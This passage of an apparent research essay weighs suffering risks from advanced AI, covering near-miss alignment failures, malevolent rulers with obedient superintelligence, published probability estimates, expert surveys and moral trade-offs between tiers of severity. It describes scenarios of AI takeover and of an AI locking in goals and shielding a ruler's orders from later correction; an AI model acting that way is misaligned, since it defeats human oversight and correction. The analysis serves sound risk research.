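Research that only makes AIs care about human values raises the risk of a near miss, while research that removes errors lowers it. Only a small part of the near-miss risk in the last column would be extreme.

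People who care most about suffering face an awkward version of this problem. Suppose that, by default, the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Making an AI oppose suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, whereas a sign flip would create the full amount. On this simple calculation, building concern for suffering into the AI does more harm than good if the probability of a sign flip is more than one in a million. Reducing Suffering offers the number only as an illustration and reaches no firm view. The calculation also treats the risk of a flip as fixed, but developers could choose a design that makes a flip much less likely.

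In 2017, Yudkowsky proposed such a design principle, which is to keep an AI's design far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. His example of what to avoid is a first advanced AI that contains an exact description of human values before its makers are sure they can get it to follow that description. Leaving the description out until they are sure would make an error less likely to lead to such a fate.

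A near miss is also only one way an AI could cause suffering. Alignment research could prevent an AI from running painful computations for its own purposes or starting a destructive conflict. It might also backfire without a near miss, because an AI that reliably obeys people will obey cruel ones too. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment research is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks. This conclusion covers only s-risks, and alignment research has other benefits, including a lower risk of extinction.

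### A cruel person with an obedient superintelligence

The best argument that extreme s-risks are underrated is that a cruel owner could cause them with an AI that does exactly what he wants, without any technical error. Past dictators all depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order or stage a coup, and all of them eventually died. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin with an obedient, highly capable AI and the technology to copy his mind into a computer. He could then rule forever with nobody able to restrain him.

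Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, worries that one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of the world. He points out that people differ enormously in how kind they are, and that those willing to take over are more likely to have dark traits. He also thinks vengefulness and sadism are more likely in humans than in AIs. The research organisation Forethought published this rough note for feedback. In a comment on the LessWrong version, someone who had been at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that people there often discussed the question, and that various people who considered it had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. Both views could be right, because human takeover might be better on average and still carry more of the extreme risk.

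Keeping such people away from power is difficult. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous ones have enough self-control to avoid crime and diagnosis, and that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. Most tests for dark traits are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both.

Sceptics can reply that even a sadist who ruled the universe would probably not cause an extreme s-risk. Sadists get pleasure from inflicting pain, and one person can pay attention to only a limited number of victims. Such a ruler might torture thousands of people and spend the rest of their resources on palaces, monuments and admirers, which would fall far short of an s-risk.

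However, a ruler with that much power wouldn't have to make suffering a priority to cause a great deal of it. Someone who controlled ten billion stars and used one for torment would be using only a ten-billionth of their resources. Vengeance and ideology may also be harder to satisfy than the wish to watch suffering, since a person who thinks all members of some group deserve to suffer doesn't need to see each one.

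Some numbers, again invented, show how much these disagreements matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one person or a small group gains control of the world, a 10% chance that whoever does so is seriously sadistic or vengeful, a 5% chance that such a ruler wants suffering on a cosmic scale, and a 50% chance that they keep control for long enough. The product is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. If the chance of wanting suffering on that scale were 50% instead, the result would be one in 800. If it were 0.1%, the result would be one in 400,000. There is almost no historical evidence for estimating this chance, because no cruel ruler has ever had the means to act on such a wish.

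Keeping control for millions of years might be easier than it looks. A ruler could lose interest, have a change of heart or fall to a rival in that time, but an AI instructed to protect the ruler's orders from any later change could keep carrying them out after the ruler stopped caring.

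## Published estimates of the probabilities

Few people have published an estimate of the probability of s-risks, and most of them gave a ratio or a short phrase instead of a percentage.

In 2017, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined a LessWrong discussion about whether s-risks deserve more attention than existential risks. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable, and that the available ways of preventing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. The second figure is not part of the probability estimate. He thought even someone who cared only about suffering should worry about nothing except "optimized suffering", which is close to the extreme tier.

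Daniel argued in the same year that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. His claim covered severe suffering in the far future, whether intended or not. A year later, on the Future of Life Institute podcast, Sotala said that some people at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk) thought risks of extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction. He added that this depended on many assumptions.

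People on LessWrong also estimate that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as some other event, but the event varies. One post lists reasons people give for not working on s-risks, including that an s-risk is only a tenth as likely as extinction. The post's own "wild guess" is that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as a multipolar takeoff, in which several AIs become very powerful at about the same time. If the probability of extinction were 3% and that of a multipolar takeoff 50%, the first estimate would put the probability of an s-risk at 0.3% and the second at 5%.

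The table lists these estimates with some mentioned earlier. None of the sources uses the three tiers, so the tier column is an interpretation.

| Source | Event | Condition | Tier | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik (2011) | Total suffering rises | Humans or their descendants settle space | Any, including increases too small for an s-risk | More probable than a fall |
| Althaus and Gloor (2016) | At least one scenario with astronomical suffering | Very powerful AI with alien values and no compassion | Any | "May be fairly high" |
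| Daniel (2017) | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale | None | Any, if the suffering is severe | Not much less likely than extinction caused by AI |
| Christiano (2017) | An s-risk, mainly "optimized suffering" | None | Mostly extreme | About 1/100 of existential risk |
| Sotala, on the views of others (2018) | "Extreme suffering" | Many assumptions | Severe or extreme | Perhaps more probable than extinction |
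| 80,000 Hours (2022) | Vastly more suffering than Earth has seen | None | Any | "May well" happen |
| 80,000 Hours (2022) | A future worse than extinction | None | Mostly severe and extreme | Much less likely than extinction |
| DiGiovanni (2023) | "The worst s-risks" | None | Mostly extreme | Much less likely than extinction |
| LessWrong post, quoting an objection | An s-risk, undefined | None | Unclear | 1/10 of extinction |
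| LessWrong post, own guess | An s-risk, undefined | None | Unclear | 1/10 of a multipolar takeoff |

Tomasik's worked comparison of the suffering that human and alien settlers would cause also includes a 50% chance that humane settlers lose control. That number is an input to the comparison, so it doesn't belong in the table as an estimate of an s-risk.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

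Turning the ratios into percentages requires a probability of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. If existential risk is treated as roughly the same as extinction from AI, Christiano's guess comes to 0.03%. Daniel's "not much less likely" might mean 2%, more than 60 times as high.

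Yet one person could agree with both of them and with most of the other sources. The probabilities below are invented to show this.

| Outcome | Probability (invented) | Estimates it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Vastly more suffering than Earth has seen | 30% | 80,000 Hours, Althaus and Gloor |
| Severe suffering that is large even compared with what we already expect | 2% | Daniel |
| A future worse than extinction | 0.3% | 80,000 Hours, one tenth of extinction |
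| An extreme s-risk | 0.03% | Christiano, DiGiovanni |

The gap between the first two rows comes from the two definitions of an s-risk, since Daniel used the stricter one from 2016.

The claim that s-risks are fairly likely is compatible with the claim that they are a hundred times less likely than extinction, because the first covers s-risks of every severity and the second mainly covers the most severe ones.

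The view Sotala reported is still hard to reconcile with Christiano's. If "extreme suffering" meant the extreme tier, some people at the Foundational Research Institute thought it was at least a hundred times as probable as Christiano did. But they may have meant any intense suffering on a vast scale, in which case their view would be much closer to Daniel's.

People also disagree about what could cause an extreme s-risk. In a 2017 discussion, Christiano thought conflict was the only proposed scenario that made sense as a route to optimized suffering, apart from causes nobody had thought of. Others in the discussion worried more about near misses. Someone who shares that worry will give extreme s-risks a higher probability than Christiano did, even if they accept his definition.

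Any probability derived from one of these ratios also depends on the probability assigned to extinction. A person who accepts Christiano's ratio and puts extinction from AI at 30% should put an extreme s-risk at 0.3%, ten times the figure for someone who accepts the same ratio but puts extinction at 3%.

DiGiovanni comes closest to setting a lower limit. He argues for concentrating on the worst outcomes, on the assumption that they are not too improbable to matter in practice. "Much less likely than extinction" could mean anything from perhaps a tenth of the extinction risk to a tiny fraction of it, and this assumption rules out only the lowest values in that range.

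These sources provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Althaus, Gloor, Daniel and DiGiovanni all published their estimates through the Center on Long-Term Risk, under its current or former name, and the people whose views Sotala reported worked there too. They read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people working independently would be.

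### The ratio of a million to one

Some estimates compare happiness with suffering instead of giving the probability of an event. For example, notable effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that the ratio of expected future happiness to expected future suffering is 1,000,000 to 1, an estimate that Althaus and Gloor reject.

Optimists expect a high ratio of happiness to suffering mainly because nearly everyone wants more happiness and less suffering, and because technology has already made many lives better. Althaus and Gloor also expect more happiness than suffering, but they think that good values don't guarantee good results and that technology has been bad for farmed animals.

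Their main objection to the million is that it leaves too little room for error. Our picture of the far future could be wrong in ways we can't foresee, and allowing for this pulls the estimate back towards a more even balance. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a wonderful future and a 1% chance of one that is exactly as bad as the wonderful one is good. Even if nothing else in the future contained any suffering, the ratio would be

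0.50 ÷ 0.01 = 50.

Reaching a million would require the probability of the terrible future to be no more than 0.00005%, or one in two million. Justifying a probability that low would take an enormous amount of evidence.

Althaus and Gloor also suspect that psychological biases inflate the ratio. People tend to think good events and scenarios they like are more probable than the evidence justifies. Thinking about vast suffering is unpleasant, and working towards a utopia is more inspiring than trying to avert a dystopia. These biases are a reason to check optimistic estimates, but a small group that studies s-risks full time could be biased in the other direction.

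The argument from unforeseen errors works well against a ratio of a million. It is much less useful for choosing between ratios of 10 and 1,000, because we can't infer the chance of a terrible future from our ignorance. Unforeseen developments may also be more likely to turn out well than badly if the people in charge are trying to make the future good.

The ratio is weak evidence of whether an s-risk will happen. If the future were certain to hold 10^35 happy beings and 10^29 equally unhappy ones, the ratio would be exactly 1,000,000 to 1. There would still be more than 10^19 times as many unhappy beings as there are humans today, so under the looser definition an s-risk would be certain. An optimist who accepts the million-to-one ratio can therefore consistently expect a milder s-risk. The ratio does rule out any sizeable chance of a future with nearly as much suffering as the best futures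 have happiness.

### What existing surveys measure

Surveys of AI experts mostly ask about extinction or lost potential. The research group AI Impacts asks machine-learning researchers about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes and gives human extinction as the example. The 5% estimate from 2018 that Kosonen cites came from such a question. A respondent who has extinction in mind and one who has a universe of suffering in mind could both answer 5%, and the results would not distinguish between them.

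Specialist surveys also group suffering risks with other bad outcomes. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports answers from 44 people who work on long-term risks from AI, out of about 117 who received the questions. They estimated how likely it was that the future would be far less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because of too little technical safety research, and 30% because AI systems fail to do what the people deploying them intended. An empty universe and one full of torment would both count as far less valuable, and so might a pleasant future much smaller than it could have been.

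*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide their probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Of these, 75 replied. The scenarios describe how the catastrophe happened, but they don't distinguish one that leaves nobody alive from one that leaves trillions in pain.

Forecasters often measure catastrophes by deaths. Seven forecasters at Samotsvety (2024), for example, estimated the chance that various catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. This measure would miss many s-risks because they involve suffering without deaths, as when someone creates suffering digital minds and keeps them running for a million years.

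### The 2026 study of 272 experts

The study by Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, has the most useful method. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. The panel included risk managers from large companies, staff of AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

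The experts considered 24 risks from AI, but judged severity only for those they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

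Without further measures, 18 of the 24 risks had an average estimated probability of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people. With pragmatic measures, that estimate fell to about 12%.

These figures are almost useless for estimating the probability of s-risks. MIT FutureTech published the full scale, on which harm is catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the permanent triumph of authoritarian rule. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the most severe level. So the 18% they gave to catastrophic harm from the concentration of power covers more than permanent dictatorship, since a large enough financial loss would also count. Catastrophic harm is the top level and has no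 upper limit, so it includes both a disaster that kills two million people and one that kills everybody.

The list included the welfare of AI systems, and 48 experts named it as one of their areas. But the scale had no column for harm to AI systems, so the instructions told experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. When they judged who was responsible for the risk, some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left these results out of their main figures and warn that the low ratings don't mean the risk is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts risks to animals too.

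One anonymous comment from the panel comes closer to an estimate of an s-risk than any of the ratings. The expert was more than 99.999% sure that the AI welfare risk was nothing, and put the chance of developing systems capable of suffering at 0.0001%, or one in a million. If we did develop them, the expert wrote, we might immediately cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming so far. Because such systems might also exist without suffering on that scale, the expert's estimate implies a probability of at most one in a million for an s-risk from digital minds within the survey's five years.

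The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 20% chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030, which is 200,000 times the anonymous expert's figure. Different definitions can't explain much of this gap. Caviola and Saad asked only about minds with roughly a human's capacity for welfare, while the expert's figure covers any system that can suffer, so the expert's figure should, if anything, be higher. Caviola and Saad's sample was probably skewed, and the expert is only one person, but the disagreement is about the facts, and sorting estimates into tiers doesn't resolve it.

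### How to ask experts about suffering

A similar study could ask about suffering if it replaced deaths and losses with levels like these. The exact thresholds are only suggestions.

| Level | The future as a whole |
|---|---|
| 1. Small | Less suffering in total than on Earth so far |
| 2. Large | Up to a thousand times as much |
| 3. Milder s-risk | More than a thousand times as much, with intense suffering in fewer than a tenth of all lives |
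| 4. Severe s-risk | More than a thousand times as much, with intense suffering in at least a tenth of all lives |
| 5. Extreme s-risk | Someone deliberately uses at least the whole output of a star to produce intense suffering |

Each future would go into the highest level it reaches, and adding up the points from the top level down would give the exceedance probabilities. Each level has to begin exactly where the one below it ends. In the Delphi study, severe financial losses ended at $10 billion and catastrophic ones began at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell into neither level.

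A five-year horizon is too short for s-risks, most of which require settling space or building vast numbers of computers. Experts could instead estimate the probability of s-risks over the whole future, then estimate it again assuming that an AI takes over or that humans settle space. Combined with the probabilities of those events, these estimates would show whether an expert's overall estimate is low because they doubt a takeover will happen or because they doubt it would lead to suffering.

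The Delphi study's two scenarios are worth keeping, because estimates for a world where nobody makes a special effort would show directly whether experts consider a milder s-risk the default. But the questions would have to describe the effort in some detail. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of pragmatic measures short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

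Experts should also separately estimate how likely it is that digital minds can suffer, then estimate the levels once assuming that they can and once assuming that they can't. Otherwise, a low answer could mean that an expert expects a kind civilisation, or a cruel one full of machines that feel nothing. For animals, the questions should specify how much an animal's life counts, because that choice can change the level assigned to the same future.

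Adding up estimates for separate causes also makes little sense. The Delphi study had no question about how likely at least one of its 24 risks was to turn catastrophic, and this can't be calculated from its results because the risks are probably correlated. Cruel rulers, near misses and conflicts between AIs are probably correlated too. It would be safer to estimate the risk for the future as a whole first and for each cause afterwards.

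One hundred points are too coarse for the extreme tier. An expert who wants to give it 0.01% needs a hundredth of a point. A chain of questions would be easier to answer. Someone might give a 10% chance to any s-risk, a 10% chance that an s-risk would be at least severe, and a 10% chance that one at least that bad would be extreme. The extreme tier then gets

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Averages can mislead when probabilities are this small. If 19 experts give an extreme s-risk a probability of 0.01% and one gives it 5%, the average is about 0.26%, which is 26 times the estimate of 19 of the 20 experts. The Delphi study's figures for catastrophic harm are also averages, so a study of s-risks should report the median and the spread as well.

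The choice of panel could matter more than the wording. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do, and that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. A panel recruited from organisations that work on s-risks would have this problem more severely. Such a panel would need experienced forecasters, consciousness researchers who doubt that machines can feel, and historians of dictatorship alongside the specialists.

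Anonymity would help too. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a researcher said he had felt uneasy answering 65% in an earlier survey when he expected respected colleagues to say 10%. He gave his real estimate anyway, but others might not give theirs, especially on a subject as strange as torture on a cosmic scale.

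## Whether milder or extreme outcomes deserve more effort

Suppose again that a milder s-risk has a probability of 10%, a severe one 1% and an extreme one 0.1%. Which tier adds most to expected suffering depends on how much worse each tier is than the one below it. The table multiplies these invented probabilities by three invented severity scales.

| Severity scale | Milder | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
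| Shallow (1, 5, 25) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Even (1, 10, 100) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steep (1, 100, 10,000) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The extreme tier adds more than the milder one if

extreme severity ÷ milder severity > milder probability ÷ extreme probability.

The right-hand side is 100 here, so an extreme s-risk has to be over 100 times as bad as a milder one to deserve more effort. In general, extreme s-risks matter most when severity rises faster than probability falls.

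The extreme tier outweighs the other two combined only if severity rises even more steeply. If severity rises by the same factor r from each tier to the next, the tiers contribute to expected suffering in the ratio 100 : 10r : r², and r² exceeds 100 + 10r only if r is above about 16. The milder tier outweighs the other two combined if r is below about 6. Between these values, no tier accounts for half of expected suffering.

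Nobody knows which scale is closest to the truth, and part of the choice is moral. If the three tiers contained equal numbers of sufferers, with pain of intensity 1, 10 and 100 respectively, someone who thinks that pain ten times as intense is ten times as bad would use the even scale, while someone who thinks badness grows with the square of intensity would use the steep one. These two people could disagree about which tier matters more even if they agreed on every fact about the future.

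### How unevenly suffering is spread across possible futures

*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) examines how much of expected suffering comes from the worst 1%, 5% or 10% of futures. It suggests modelling suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful actors cooperate and what they value. Such a product roughly follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few very large values pull up the average. In this model, the worst 1% of futures account for a fraction Φ(σ − 2.33) of expected suffering, where σ measures how spread out the distribution is and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

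| σ | Suffering in a future one standard deviation worse than the median | Share of expected suffering from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times the median | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 times the median | 37% |
| 3 | 20 times the median | 75% |

There are no data for choosing σ, so the article looks at other kinds of harm. Wars and natural disasters have heavy tails, meaning that a few events do much of the damage. Yet hardly anyone plans for an earthquake that kills half the population, and police forces spend much, but not all, of their resources on the worst crimes. Some people consider factory farming by far the largest source of suffering that humans cause today, but industrial fishing and insect farming may rival it. The article finds only moderate support for concentrating on the worst outcomes. It recommends giving them a significant fraction of the available resources and spending the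 rest on other outcomes.

These analogies are imperfect because a war can't kill more people than exist, whereas future technology could create new victims. The article accepts that most futures may contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, but questions whether expected suffering varies by more than a factor of a million between the situations civilisation could end up in. The steep scale, on which an extreme s-risk is 10,000 times as bad as a milder one, fits well within that range.

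On the even scale, the worst 1% of futures contain 63% of the expected suffering from s-risks, but nine in ten of these futures are severe s-risks rather than extreme ones. Focusing on the worst cases therefore doesn't necessarily mean focusing on deliberate cruelty.

### The argument for aiming at the worst cases

DiGiovanni, drawing on work by Lukas Gloor, gives two premises for concentrating on the worst cases. The first is that a few factors that people alive today can influence account for much of the expected future suffering. The second is that steering from the worst futures towards the median one prevents many times more suffering than steering from the median future towards one with no suffering.

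Suppose the median future contains 1 unit of suffering and the worst one contains 1,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst future to the median one prevents 9.99 units in expectation, while moving one percentage point from the median future to one without suffering prevents 0.01. DiGiovanni points out that the observable universe seems to contain little suffering compared with what it could, since we know of no civilisation that is settling space and filling it with sentient minds. Suffering could therefore increase by much more than it could decrease.

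This is convincing as long as s-risks are not the default, but it mainly shows that s-risks matter more than the ordinary suffering of a world like today's. Preventing a milder s-risk would also move a bad future towards the median, so the premise gives no reason to prefer work on extreme s-risks. If a milder s-risk were the default, the median future would contain astronomical suffering, and removing that suffering might be worth more than preventing a worse but rare outcome.

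The premise about a few factors is more doubtful. DiGiovanni uses mental health as an analogy. If most mental illnesses have no single root cause, someone promoting mental health may have to choose among separate treatments for many conditions. S-risks do have some plausible common causes. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, lists advanced technology, large-scale space settlement, conflict, malevolent people and a lack of preventive work. He emphasizes the ability to create vast numbers of new beings, because a fixed population limits how many can suffer.

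But these headings are broad, and Baumann suspects that most s-risks will come from developments nobody can foresee. A few futures can also be far worse than the rest even if no small group of factors is responsible. If suffering depends on many independent factors multiplied together, halving the average value of any one of them halves expected suffering. Work on a single factor, such as trust between governments, could then achieve as much as work on the worst scenario anyone has described.

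DiGiovanni also considers the objection that we can't predict our effects on the distant future. He replies that the world may enter a "persistent state" that lasts for a very long time. An AI that takes over and locks in its goals could create one. To influence the far future, we would only have to make one such state more likely than another in the near term. He accepts that it may still be very hard to tell which states are more prone to s-risks.

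### Small probabilities and what effort can change

Probabilities as small as 0.1% are hard to estimate, and errors can reverse the ranking of the tiers. On the steep scale, the extreme tier contributes 10 units at a probability of 0.1% but only 0.1 at 0.001%, no more than the milder tier. If both probabilities seem equally likely to be correct, the right one to use is their average, about 0.05%, rather than the lower figure, and this still gives the extreme tier 5 units. Bias is a bigger problem than uncertainty, because people who search for the worst scenarios tend to pick ones whose probability or severity they have overestimated.

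The sum can also fail to have a finite value. If the even scale continued beyond the extreme tier, with each further level ten times as bad and a tenth as likely, each level would add another 0.1, and with no worst level, expected suffering would be infinite. A physical limit on how much suffering the universe can hold would keep this sum finite, but its size would depend on that limit, which nobody can calculate precisely. According to Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future*, under certain probability distributions over the value of the future, someone who uses expected values and cares impartially about the total can't compare any two options, even identical ones. Wilkinson finds this absurd but sees no obvious way to avoid it.

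Expected suffering also measures only how much is at stake, while a project's value depends on how much of that suffering it prevents. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* suggests that some scenarios may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent. Removing 1% of the extreme risk does as much good as removing the entire milder risk on the steep scale, but only as much as removing 0.25% of it on the shallow scale.

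It is unclear whether milder or extreme outcomes are easier to influence. Milder ones may be easier because people can practise on existing problems. Campaigners can check whether an animal welfare law works, but they can't test a safeguard against a cosmic torturer. On the other hand, efforts to prevent extreme outcomes may meet less resistance, because hardly anyone wants those outcomes, while many people profit from cheap animal products and might profit from cheap digital workers. DiGiovanni suggests that stopping malevolent people may be easier than finding ways to influence AI predictably. He also thinks that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only part of the problem of controlling AI.

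Another worry is fanaticism. If severity can always make up for improbability, whoever imagines the worst outcome sets everyone else's priorities, as in Pascal's mugging.

Ignoring very small probabilities would solve this, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that it makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds. Someone with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would see no reason to reduce an extreme s-risk from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in a million, even if doing so took no resources. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* discusses a different departure from expected value, risk aversion. Some decision theories hold that people may reasonably give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. A risk-averse person would put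 more effort into extreme s-risks than the table suggests.

### Whether pleasure can be as cheap as pain

How much an extreme s-risk matters compared with extinction depends partly on whether the same resources could have produced as much happiness as suffering. Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 blog post that hardware built for the purpose could produce as much pleasure as pain from the same amount of energy.

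Suppose the best possible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. A future that spends all its resources on suffering is then worth −k × d, where k is a person's exchange rate and d is how many units of suffering can be produced with the energy needed for one unit of happiness. If extinction has a probability of 3% and the terrible future 0.1%, the expected losses are

extinction: 0.03 × 1 = 0.03

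terrible future: 0.001 × (1 + k × d).

The terrible future matters more than extinction if k × d is above 29. For a classical utilitarian, k is 1. If Shulman is right, d is also 1, and extinction accounts for 15 times as much expected loss as the terrible future. If the same resources can produce 100 times as much pain as pleasure, the terrible future accounts for over three times as much expected loss as extinction. These figures assume that all resources in the terrible future go into suffering. If only one star in ten billion is used that way, the future loses very little of its value by classical utilitarian standards.

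In *Reply to Shulman's "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?"*, Knutsson (2017) accepts that future beings could experience more intense pleasure and pain than humans can, but objects that Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources and effort needed to create the hardware and software, and pain may be easier to build. The objection matters most if the builders are hurried or incompetent, since they might produce pain but fail to produce pleasure. It matters less if someone can copy one working design across a billion stars, because designing it then takes very few resources compared with running it.

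There may also be a limit to how good pleasure can get. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* considers the view that people act mainly to satisfy their needs and desires. If so, there may be no pleasures beyond perfect contentment, and it makes little sense to ask whether the best pleasure is as intense as the worst pain. Someone who accepts this would expect more energy to increase each being's suffering but, past a certain point, not its happiness.

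In the 2017 discussion on LessWrong, a participant argued that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential risk without being a million times less probable. Paul Christiano replied that one should divide the expected value of one by that of the other. Given this uncertainty, averaging estimates of how many times worse an s-risk might be can give a very different answer.

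For example, suppose a star can produce either 100 units of suffering or an unknown amount of happiness, with a 50% chance that the amount is 100 units and a 50% chance that it is only 1. The ratio of suffering to happiness is then either 1 or 100.

Average of the ratios: (1 + 100) ÷ 2 = 50.5

Ratio of the averages: 100 ÷ 50.5 ≈ 2

The second figure is the relevant one, because if happiness turns out to be easy to produce, there is much more of it to lose. So a 50% chance that pleasure is a hundred times harder to produce than pain only doubles the relative importance of suffering. The effect would be larger if pain turned out to be unexpectedly easy to produce. If a star could produce 100 units of happiness for certain, and either 100 or 10,000 units of suffering with equal probability, the ratio of the averages would also be 50.5.

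This method needs a common unit, which moral theories don't share. Someone unsure whether to weight suffering at 1 or 1,000 gets different averages depending on whether they assume the two theories agree on the value of happiness or on the badness of suffering. Christiano's point therefore undermines a ratio of a million to one but doesn't establish the right ratio.

### What different moral views recommend

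| Moral view | Milder | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused, with a finite exchange rate | Important even in a happy future | Important | First if the severity scale is steep |
| No amount of lesser pain outweighs extreme pain | Important mainly for those in extreme pain | Depends on how many are in extreme pain | Usually first |
| Classical utilitarianism | Worth fixing if the happy lives remain | Can be worse than extinction | First only if likely enough or large enough |
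| Moral uncertainty | Favours narrowly targeted solutions | Wide agreement on prevention | Widest agreement on prevention |

For suffering-focused views with a finite exchange rate, the choice between tiers depends mostly on expected suffering and on how much of it an effort can prevent. On the shallow scale, these views favour the milder tier unless the extreme risk is at least four times as easy to reduce.

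People who don't think of themselves as suffering-focused can also have reason to care about milder s-risks in happy futures. DiGiovanni describes a common moral view that another miserable life is just as bad however many there already are, while additional happy lives add less and less value. On this view, if a future has 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, the last happy beings add almost no value, but every unhappy one counts in full.

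Some people think no number of lesser pains can outweigh extreme pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* explains how someone can reach nearly the same conclusion without an absolute rule. If badness rises much faster than intensity, a single instance of the most extreme suffering could be worse than any physically possible amount of milder suffering. A weaker claim is that the expected amount of extreme suffering is so large that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be worse.

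A milder s-risk can also involve torture-level pain, so neither version necessarily favours the extreme tier. If one in a million of 10^25 sufferers were in such pain, there would be 10^19 victims. Someone who gives extreme pain absolute priority would have to compare the expected number of such victims in each tier. Accidental agony in a likely milder s-risk could then matter more than deliberate agony in a very unlikely extreme one.

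Classical utilitarians would want to fix the cause of a milder s-risk while keeping the happy lives that exist alongside the suffering. They have more reason to worry about extreme s-risks, which could make the future worse than extinction by their standards.

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right might choose actions that many views support. DiGiovanni argues that this favours reducing s-risks, because severe suffering is bad on most moral views, but these views differ about what is good. Others reply that moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction, so that humanity has time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni answers that s-risks, like extinction, tend to occur in futures where human values no longer guide what happens. Extinction is still a serious concern for anyone who gives weight to the views on which it is terrible.

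The ethics of risk offers a way to judge these choices without adding up happiness and suffering. In Knutsson's example, it is acceptable to drive a little less cautiously to get an injured person to hospital, but not to expose pedestrians to the same danger just to increase somebody's pleasure. He thinks settling space to create happy lives resembles the second case. The people who would suffer if it went badly can't consent, and they probably wouldn't be the people who would have been happy if it had gone well.

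Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create happy lives should generally be limited to measures that don't increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering. Classical utilitarians would reject this limit, since it could rule out saving humanity if doing so raised that risk even slightly. Knutsson also doubts that positive value exists, though he says his analysis doesn't simply apply that view.

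### What to do about each tier

| Intervention | Milder s-risks | Extreme s-risks |
|---|---|---|
| More stable and cooperative politics | Reduces | Reduces |
| Training people who can act later | Probably reduces | Probably reduces |
| Keeping cruel people out of power | Little effect | Reduces |
| Preventing threats between AIs | Little effect | Reduces |
| Widening moral concern | Mostly reduces | May increase |
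| Aligning AI with human values | Mostly reduces | May reduce or increase |

Political reform could plausibly help prevent both milder and extreme outcomes. Baumann suggests reducing polarisation through voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting. A political system that favours compromise could let a minority who care about animals or digital minds prevent much of the suffering that others are indifferent to. It could also make wars less likely and democracies harder for a dictator to take over. But these benefits are indirect, and many people already work on political reform for other reasons, so an extra donor may add little.

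Baumann would also like clearer rules for space, where the lack of a coherent legal framework could lead to severe conflicts. Rules about who may settle where could reduce the risk of war, and rules about spreading animals or running digital minds could also address milder s-risks. He considers distributing technology so that no single actor could cause an s-risk, but doesn't see a concrete way to do it.

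For the extreme tier, he proposes legal research on how to keep laws against extortion in force under very different conditions, and perhaps UN conventions against using AI to make threats. Researchers can also study how AI systems bargain. DiGiovanni worries that separately trained AIs might apply incompatible standards of fairness, which coordination between developers could help prevent. Arguing against retribution as an end in itself would also mainly help with extreme s-risks. These measures would do little for chickens or digital workers whose owners mean them no harm.

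Widening people's moral concern targets the indifference behind milder s-risks, but it can backfire. People who value animals or digital minds may want to create more of them, and some of those beings could have miserable lives. Wider concern could also make a near miss worse by giving the AI more kinds of beings to harm. Baumann adds that needlessly controversial campaigns could provoke a lasting backlash, and that severe conflict involving altruistic movements is a possible source of s-risks. He recommends also developing suffering-focused ethics, partly to counter these dangers. But people with other values might respond by promoting theirs, and the two efforts could cancel out.

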